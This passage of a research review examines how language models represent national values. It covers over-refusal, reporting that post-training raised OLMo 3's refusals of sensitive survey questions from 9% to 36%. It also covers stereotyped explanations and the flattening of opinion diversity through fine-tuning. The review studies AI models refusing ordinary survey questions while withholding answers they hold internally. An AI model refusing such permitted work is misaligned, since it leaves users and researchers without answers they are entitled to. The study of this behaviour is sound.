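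However, models do lack some cultural knowledge. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions that originated in 11 language groups. The models were often confident about cultures they knew little about, and their answers changed when the researchers repeated a question. Letting them look up documents only partly helped. All three studies tested facts, but the same checks make sense for values. Dang and colleagues tested values and found that a more detailed country prompt brought small models closer to survey positions, especially for Vietnam and India. The improvement was not statistically significant for Llama 3.2 3B.

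### The answer behind a refusal

*I Am Aligned, But With Whom?* (Zahraei and Asgari, October 2025) reported that models sometimes refuse a question while their internal probabilities strongly favour one answer. That version tested seven models, and the revised study, by Zahraei and colleagues, tests 26, including GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, several versions of OLMo 3 and models built for Arabic speakers. It uses 864 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) and the Arab Opinion Index to ask about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa.

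A model that started its reply with "I cannot" also gave some probability to starting with a number on the answer scale. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of those numbers to add up to 1 and calculated the model's average answer. Their mean-based score is 1 minus the gap between that average and the survey average, measured as a share of the scale.

For example, Libyans rate the justifiability of homosexuality at 1.1 out of 10 on average. If a refusing model's rescaled probabilities are 80% for 1 and 20% for 6, its withheld answer is 2.0, which scores 0.90.

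On 29 sensitive questions, answers that the models withheld scored 0.718 on average, while answers they gave freely scored 0.690. The difference is only about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, but we would not expect a model with no relevant knowledge to be more accurate when it refuses.

There are several reasons for caution:

- **The choice of questions matters.** The researchers selected the 29 questions themselves. Three language models later picked out a wider set of 222, which included all 29, and there the difference in average scores disappeared. The full distribution of withheld answers was still closer to the survey, but by less than on the original 29. The researchers conclude that the effect is specific to certain topics.
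- **The probabilities depend on wording.** When models did answer, their most probable option matched their answer 92.5% of the time. But reversing the option labels for one model, Tulu 3 8B, changed its score on a question by 0.147 on average. Even after increases and decreases partly cancelled out, the net change was 0.070, more than twice the main result. The scores for individual questions are therefore unreliable.
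- **Some "refusals" were answers.** Three people checked 500 replies that an automated judge had labelled as refusals and found an answer in 27% of them. This doesn't seem to have caused the result. When the researchers excluded replies that were probably mislabelled, the difference within the same question rose from 0.025 to 0.030.
- **The withheld answers say little about particular countries.** In most models, they favoured the named country's majority answer only slightly more than other countries' majority answers. The models may be withholding a general picture of the region rather than knowledge of Libya.

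The effect of post-training is clearest in OLMo 3 32B, whose developers publish the model at each stage. It refused to answer the sensitive questions 9% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 19% after preference training and 36% in its final version. Over the same stages, the accuracy score of the answers it still gave rose from 0.60 to 0.67.

Experiments on the models' internal workings also suggest that training can block an answer without removing the information behind it. The internal feature the researchers identified in one model did not carry over to others. They also found signs that later stages of processing partly counteract the cultural information, so some of it may be lost as well as withheld.

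### Suppressed answers and wrong ones

Zahraei and colleagues classed 11 of the 29 questions as suppressed, because models often refused them but were fairly accurate when they answered. They classed nine as misrepresented, because models usually answered them and got them wrong. The other nine caused no particular problem. The table shows results by topic for post-trained models, which answered in English as if they were a person from the country.

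| Topic | Questions | Refusal rate | Score when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ | 3 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Domestic violence | 3 | 27% | 0.84 |
| Gender equality | 8 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Religious tolerance | 6 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Social stigma | 2 | 12% | 0.48 |
| Racial and ethnic tolerance | 3 | 7% | 0.69 |
| Other | 4 | 35% | 0.79 |

Most of the misrepresented questions concern gender equality. Domestic violence is a better example of suppression, because models refused to answer questions about it more than a quarter of the time but were accurate when they did answer.

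The LGBTQ+ questions are harder to classify. The researchers count two of the three as suppressed and describe the answers as reasonably accurate, but the topic has the same average score as gender equality. A model's answers on a subject may be both suppressed and inaccurate about what people think.

The classification also depends on the score the researchers chose to separate misrepresented questions from unproblematic ones. They did not preset a refusal threshold for suppressed questions, and instead used a clustering method to separate them from the rest.

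### What rewording and translation recover

If a model has learned an answer but won't state it as its own, asking what other people think might help. On the sensitive questions, the 26 models refused 21.8% of the time when the prompt named no country, 24.1% when they were told to answer as an average person from a given country (persona framing), and 17.6% when they were asked how such a person would respond (third-person framing). Compared with naming no country, third-person framing raised the score by 0.081 and persona framing by 0.031.

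In one case, ALLaM 7B, an Arabic model, was asked to answer as a Qatari whether it would support a woman as head of government, and it refused. When asked how a Qatari would respond, it answered 2 on a four-point scale, which is also the survey average.

Zahraei and colleagues tested whether third-person framing releases suppressed answers. If it does, the answers the model still withholds should be less accurate than those it gives. As expected, withheld answers were further from the survey than given answers under third-person framing, though they were closer under persona framing. This reversal occurred only on the sensitive questions. Third-person framing did not fix the misrepresented answers, including most of those about gender equality.

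Fewer refusals can't explain the whole benefit, though. GPT-5 was among the models that gained most, yet it refused sensitive questions slightly less often than neutral ones. In Wedgwood and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.4 also did better with third-person framing while answering almost the same share of questions. Asking for a prediction may improve the answers a model already gives, as well as reduce refusals.

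Third-person framing brought the average answer closer to the survey but made the distribution of answers fit slightly worse (a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.451, against 0.435 with persona framing). It is therefore more useful for estimating the typical Qatari's views than for estimating how much Qataris disagree.

Asking in Arabic, Persian or Turkish instead of English lowered the score by 0.050 on average across all the questions. The drop was smallest for Arabic with persona framing (0.016) and largest for Persian with third-person framing (0.092). On the sensitive questions, persona prompts produced fewer refusals in the local language than in English (16.2% against 24.1%), so more refusals did not cause the drop. When asked in Arabic, models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of the questions, compared with 46.5% in English. The study can't separate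 weaker language ability from weaker cultural understanding, so part of the drop may be the kind of language penalty that *The Masked Advantage* measured.

Refusals also depend on the persona or country in the prompt. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused the same political questions 1.6 times as often with a conservative persona as with a liberal one. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese models refused political requests about China more often than identical requests about other countries. The models could still distinguish criticism of a government from calls for collective action, even when they refused both, which is another example of a model withholding something it can recognise. According to *GYROval* (2026), refusals partly reflect regulation and safety policy, so a refusal shouldn't count as a value in its own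 right.

### When a model can no longer take the other side

A model might answer every question but always from the same point of view, whatever the prompt asks for, and this is harder to notice than a refusal. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) tested whether ordinary training methods can cause this.

The researchers used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas built on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students checked them. Each question has two reasonable answers, one for each end of a dimension. In a disagreement with a team leader, for example, someone might defend their own view or defer to the leader's experience.

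The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one end of one dimension. With six dimensions and two ends, this made 12 versions of each model. They kept back all the questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing. They then measured:

- **default choice:** how often the model picks the trained side when the prompt specifies no view
- **steerability:** how often it follows both sides when the prompt describes each in turn and insists on it "without exception"
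- **recognition:** how often it can tell which answer fits each description, without having to adopt that view

For the last two, a question counts only if the model gets both sides right. Random guessing would pass a quarter of the time, and a model that always picks the same answer would never pass.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 after supervised fine-tuning, averaged over its 12 versions. The last column shows the effect of a further round of training designed to restore recognition.

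| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Steerability had fallen to 27% after only 48 training steps, each on a single question. The effects were almost as strong on work and family questions, which the training had not covered, so the models had learned a general preference and not just a set of answers.

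Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the loss. When models answered in their own words, another model used a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, to rate how well they followed the instruction. For instructions to take the side that training opposed, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. Models that almost never chose the opposing option could often still argue for it.

A model can default to one side and still be steerable. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), GPT-4.1 mini adopted the trained side almost completely by default at every setting. At the weakest setting, it still followed and recognised both sides on more than 80% of questions, but at the strongest, it did so on fewer than 25%. A developer who measures only default answers would miss this difference.

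Disagreement in the training data didn't always prevent a strong default. When preference labels were split 75–25, Llama 3.1 still chose the majority side on 93% of questions after strong reward training. With a 55–45 split, it did so on 70%.

### Can't or won't?

When steering failed, the model usually failed the recognition test on the same question. Dierking and colleagues call this a "can't" failure, as opposed to a "won't" failure, in which the model recognises the right answer but doesn't give it.

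To test the link, they trained the one-sided Llama models to identify which answer fitted each description, using both sides of every training question. They did not train the models to adopt either view. Even so, steerability returned to 95%, while the models mostly kept their one-sided defaults. This suggests that the models had not permanently lost the ability to express the other side, even though they could not do so when asked before this training. But the recognition and steering prompts are worded similarly, so some of the improvement may come from practice with that kind of prompt.

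A second experiment weakens the idea that models become less steerable because they lose recognition. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 on American survey questions that divided very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66% and recognition to 64%. The original model was already hard to steer on these questions, so low steerability alone doesn't prove that post-training caused it.

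These experiments are deliberately extreme. Commercial developers train on many kinds of data at once, most of which has little to do with culture, and Dierking and colleagues don't present their models as typical assistants. But *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) provides some evidence from ordinary models. It found that released instruction-tuned models adapt poorly to information in the prompt. Models trained with its alternative post-training method could usually be steered as well as the original pretrained models, so post-training doesn't have to reduce steerability.

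### Training towards a set mix of views

Recognition training restores steerability but leaves the default one-sided. Dierking and colleagues also propose changing the training goal itself. The developer chooses how often each view should appear in the model's answers, and training then pursues the usual reward while penalising departures from that mix. In theory, the best solution under this penalty is:

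- share of a view ∝ (share under ordinary reward training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

α ranges from 0, where the target has no effect, to 1, where the model matches it exactly. If ordinary training would produce individualist answers 99% of the time and the target is an even split, an α of 0.5 lowers that share only to 91%, and an α of 0.9 lowers it to 61%. The penalty changes how often each view appears, but not the relative likelihood of answers within each view.

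The practical version is called stance-distribution matching. One language model decides whether a question involves the chosen dimension, and another rates each answer from 1 to 7 by which side it takes. The training program keeps a running count of the ratings and gives extra reward to answers that bring the mix of ratings closer to the target.

The researchers tried this twice with a Llama 3 8B model, rewarding one side of one dimension while setting a target for another. In the first run, the model's preference for the rewarded side, which favours competition and success, rose from 43% to 97%. Its answers about hierarchy also moved closer to their target, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence (zero for a perfect match) falling from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, the divergence for individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The researchers attribute this smaller proportional drop (40%, against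 59% in the first run) to a partial conflict between the two goals, since many questions involved both dimensions.

The program counts views across all relevant questions together, so a model could reach an even split by always taking the individualist side on work and the collectivist side on family. The experiments also didn't test whether the method preserves steerability, meaning the model's ability to take one side when instructed to.

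### A test for telling the cases apart

A reader can combine the two studies' methods using only a chatbot's written answers. The reader chooses a survey question on which two countries differ widely, finds the published results for both, and gives the model four requests for each country. The table shows the pattern each problem should produce if it occurs alone.

| Request | Missing or wrong knowledge | Suppression | Lost steerability |
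|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as a person from the country | Wrong answer | Refusal | Same answer for both countries |
| Estimate how people there answered | Wrong estimate | Fairly accurate estimate | May be accurate |
| Answer according to a view that the prompt describes | Follows the description | Follows it or refuses | Keeps to its usual answer |
| Say which answer fits the described view | Correct | Correct | Often wrong |

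The third request is the most useful for separating missing knowledge from lost steerability. It states the view itself, for example that religion should guide public life, so the model doesn't need to know which country holds it. If the model can express the view when the prompt describes it but not when the prompt names the country, it probably doesn't associate the country with that view. If it can't express the view either way and doesn't refuse, the problem is more likely to be lost steerability.

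Each request needs several wordings and both orders of the answer options. Otherwise, a model that always picks the first option could seem to be no longer steerable. One question isn't enough, because a model may know what people in a country think about religion but misrepresent their views on women's work, and the same model can have all three problems.

The test also can't show what caused a problem. To establish that post-training removed an ability, researchers need to give the same requests to an earlier version of the model, which is usually possible only when the developer has published one.

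## Is a closer match to a national survey the right aim?

Most attempts to improve cultural value alignment aim to bring a model's answers closer to a country's survey answers. But a model can score better on average while losing differences between countries or serving some people worse, and for some uses even a perfect match would be the wrong target.

### What a better average can hide

*Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang et al., September 2026) compared six small models before and after fine-tuning on World Values Survey answers. The models answered 31 questions as 80 respondents from each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Tajikistan and the United States. The prompts gave each respondent's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status.

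The study computes two scores out of 100, both based on the similarity between pairs of answers. For ordered options, similarity is 1 minus the gap between the two answers as a share of the scale. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the people it simulates. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers for people from different countries.

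Fine-tuning raised every model's alignment, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but sharply reduced the diversity of its answers. The last two columns show the average number of different options the model used per question across all the people it played.

| Model | Diversity, prompt only | Diversity, fine-tuned | Options used, prompt only | Options used, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.48 | 1.07 |
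| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.31 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.64 | 1.19 |
| Survey respondents | 37.9 | – | 3.61 | – |

After fine-tuning, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 gave the same answer to most questions whatever persona the prompt assigned, yet their alignment scores rose. A model can therefore score better on cultural alignment even when the country in the prompt has little effect on its answers.

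The human diversity score includes differences between individuals as well as between countries, so a model that gave each country's most common answer would probably also fall short of 37.9. But that can't explain why some models gave all 14 countries the same answer. Higher diversity isn't always better, since some of the variety before fine-tuning may have been error.

The fine-tuned models usually moved towards the most common human answer, but not always. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, nearly all of them answered "Do not trust very much" every time, although 53.8% of people chose "Trust somewhat". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models chose an answer close to most people's. But "Trust somewhat" would have scored better, because an option chosen by more than half of people has the smallest average gap from everyone's answers.

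The researchers also measured alignment with the Nigerian group that the models matched worst. After training on all 14 countries, it fell from 51.5 to 37.6 for Qwen2.5 and from 50.4 to 42.5 for Llama 3.1, barely changed for Llama 3, and rose slightly for the other three models. When the researchers left American and Australian answers out of the training data, it fell for all six, by 3% to 24%. This shows that alignment can fall for some people while the average improves, but the researchers don't say who belongs to the group, so we can't tell which Nigerians were affected.

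An average can hide a minority's views. Suppose 80 of 100 people rate the justifiability of divorce at 2 out of 10, and the other 20, who belong to a minority, rate it at 7. The national mean is 3. The table compares four models that each simulate all 100 people.

| Model's answers | Mean | Total variation from the national answers | Average error, majority | Average error, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
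| Always 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1 | 4 |
| Always 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 for 80% and 7 for 20%, at random | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 for the majority, 7 for the minority | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first model matches the mean exactly with an answer that nobody gave. The third reproduces the whole national distribution but represents members of the minority no better than the first. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives a more extreme case, in which 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose an option. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the national figure of 50%, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

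### Do more detailed personas help?

Adding details about a person to the prompt does not reliably solve this problem. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* tested this with Qwen 2.5 7B on 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. When the prompt gave only gender, age and birth year, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, but further details, such as education, income and politics, did not consistently improve it.

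Within countries, simulated answers were almost unrelated to those of the people they were meant to represent. The median correlation was at most 0.03, compared with 0.21 for a regression fitted to the survey using five demographic facts. The model's country averages weren't very accurate either, with a typical error of 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries gave a typical error of 0.056.

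Training can make better use of such details. *ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes people in 14 countries by up to four attributes: gender, education, urban or rural residence, and marital status. Its method changes one attribute at a time and trains the model to shift its answers by as much as the survey answers differ between the two groups that differ in that attribute. It also trains the model on each group's most common answer to keep the overall level of the model's answers right.

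They scored Llama 3.1 8B by how closely its answers matched each group's distribution, with 100 as a perfect match. The figures below are averages over the 14 countries.

| Training | One attribute | Four attributes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Most common answers only | 80.3 | 79.3 |
| Full distribution of answers (an earlier method, SimLLM) | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ACE-Align | 85.9 | 85.4 |

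Training on only the most common answers made the match worse. Training on the full distribution of answers achieved about two-thirds of ACE-Align's gain. Much of the benefit therefore comes from showing the model that people disagree.

Comparing attributes also helps describe a model's errors. Luo and colleagues call it stereotyping when a model exaggerates the difference an attribute makes, and erasure when the model understates it. The most influential attribute varies by country and topic. On economic values, for example, it was gender in Australia and residence in India. But dividing respondents into finer groups makes the survey estimates noisier, and the training included groups with as few as ten respondents.

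ACE-Align doesn't cover age. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) represent each country with a young, a middle-aged and an older persona, plus one for the country as a whole. They point out that if three personas mildly favour an option and one strongly opposes it, the average is still mildly in favour. One step of their method therefore penalises changes that move the model away from any persona.

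On dilemmas about whom to save in a crash, the method reduced the distance between six of seven models' choices and the preferences of 20 countries by 10% to 24%. Most of the gain came from averaging the personas and from pooling earlier decisions for the same country, not from the step that protects a dissenting persona. The main test compared the results with national preferences, so it doesn't measure whether older or younger people were better represented.

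### Right answers with stereotyped reasons

Naming a country can also make a model exaggerate how its people differ from others. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues asked an Anthropic model whether sex between unmarried adults was morally acceptable. By default, the model gave "Morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, although about 31% of both Russians and Americans chose that answer. When the researchers asked how someone from Russia would respond, the probability rose to 73.9%. The model gave "Morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose it. The model's explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality.

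A model can also give the right answer for a stereotyped reason. Asked how someone from Turkey would respond, the same model answered that the government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests, a view shared by 57% of Turkish respondents. But part of its explanation was that "deference to authority" was still common in Turkey compared with Western democracies. A survey score would count the answer as a success because it doesn't measure the reasons.

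Exaggeration also occurs in other models. In simulated surveys by Chae and colleagues, one prompting method exaggerated the differences between countries in 33 of 36 combinations of country and model.

### Whose values should a model express?

Dao-Sy and colleagues argue that a model is never neutral, and that a model with a single default applies one population's moral preferences in every country that uses it. The countries furthest from that default also tend to have the least data and computing power to change it, and the least influence over developers. On this view, matching a model to each user's society corrects an existing imbalance.

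However, the beliefs a survey records may not be right. Wedgwood and colleagues warn against treating survey answers as a social ideal, and they also question whether using a language implies anything about a person's values. Matching the country also serves users worse when they disagree with most of their compatriots. Matching each individual instead has a drawback too. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that models trained on human feedback can agree with users so readily that they no longer encounter different views.

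**One default that users can override** would let people choose for themselves, without the model guessing their values from their country. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that a model is of little use to people who don't share its values if they can't steer it towards their own. They support steering within an acceptable range but don't defend any particular default. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes this approach in terms of "user sovereignty".

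A right to change a model's default helps only people who know about it and can use it. Dao-Sy and colleagues note that someone affected by a model's decision often can't see the default and has little power to change it. For example, a patient may not know which instructions a hospital gave its AI assistant. Sorensen and colleagues also acknowledge that steering a model by broad groups can produce stereotypes.

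Sorensen and colleagues also propose that a model could present all the reasonable answers to a disputed question. They argue that this encourages people to deliberate, whereas confident advice from a model can sway their judgement. Presenting them all also avoids having to choose which country's majority view to follow.

If a model presents a range of reasonable answers, somebody must decide which answers are reasonable, and a badly chosen range can give weak claims the same standing as strong ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. Even then, a list of views may not help someone who needs a decision, and a model can't list several views when an application requires a single answer.

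One position is that a model should keep some values fixed whatever a survey shows, because majority norms can harm people within a society. Turkish survey respondents, for instance, rated homosexuality as hardly justifiable on average. A model that adopted this view when advising a gay person in Turkey would match the survey but harm that person. Sorensen and colleagues accept limits on matching a population's opinions, because a model that reproduces those opinions also reproduces the harmful ones. Anthropic applied a version of this position when it trained the model in Durmus and colleagues' study using principles drawn partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

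The main objection to guiding a model by general principles is that a developer could present its own culture's values as universal. Such principles also leave many survey questions open, such as how important thrift or God should be. Anthropic's model had principles of this kind, but its default answers were still closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

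Strict principles can also leave out the duties people owe to relatives and friends. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found that models expected people to give loyalty more weight than the models did in their own decisions. It cites Varshney's argument that alignment should include situation-specific duties as well as universal principles. This objection is stronger against a long list of fixed values than against a short, published list of protections from serious harm.

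### Different uses need different targets

**Simulating a survey** requires reproducing the full range of opinion, including views a developer would not want an assistant to endorse. If a model softened hostile answers about a minority, researchers would underestimate the hostility the minority faces. Total variation or normalised Wasserstein distance suits this use, provided researchers also report it for groups within the country and allow for sampling error.

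Evaluations also need a separate check for missing opinions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives an example in which 70% of a group choose one option, 20% a second and 10% a third, while a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, although the model has left out the view of one person in ten. The model's predictions should also be more accurate than a simple estimate, such as the average of neighbouring countries.

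When a model is **advising a person**, a national survey is useful as information about other people. If a Turkish father asks how to tell his parents that his son is gay, the survey can help the model anticipate their reaction. But the model can't learn from the survey what the father believes or what would be good for his son. Yao and colleagues found that even people's own questionnaire answers barely predicted which values they would put first in specific situations.

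The better measure of a model's advice is how faithfully it follows the aims and values the person has stated, within any limits the developer has set. The person, or others who know the situation, would have to judge this. Researchers can also name a country in the prompt when it has no bearing on the problem, and check whether the advice changes. Distance from a national average is a poor measure because advice can score well by assuming the person agrees with the majority.

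**Writing for a public**, such as an explanation of a proposed divorce law, means addressing people who disagree. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* proposes two measures for this:

- coverage = views in the text that people hold / all views that people hold
- validity = views in the text that people hold / all views in the text

Suppose people hold four main views of the law. A text that presents only the most popular one has a validity of 1 but a coverage of 0.25. A text that presents three of the four, plus one that nobody holds, scores 0.75 on both. Neither measure shows how common each view is, so the text should also report survey percentages where they exist.

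The same review covers 70 works available by 14 October 2026. It found only four that tested coverage against suitable human evidence, and none of them did so for a particular country or for groups within one.
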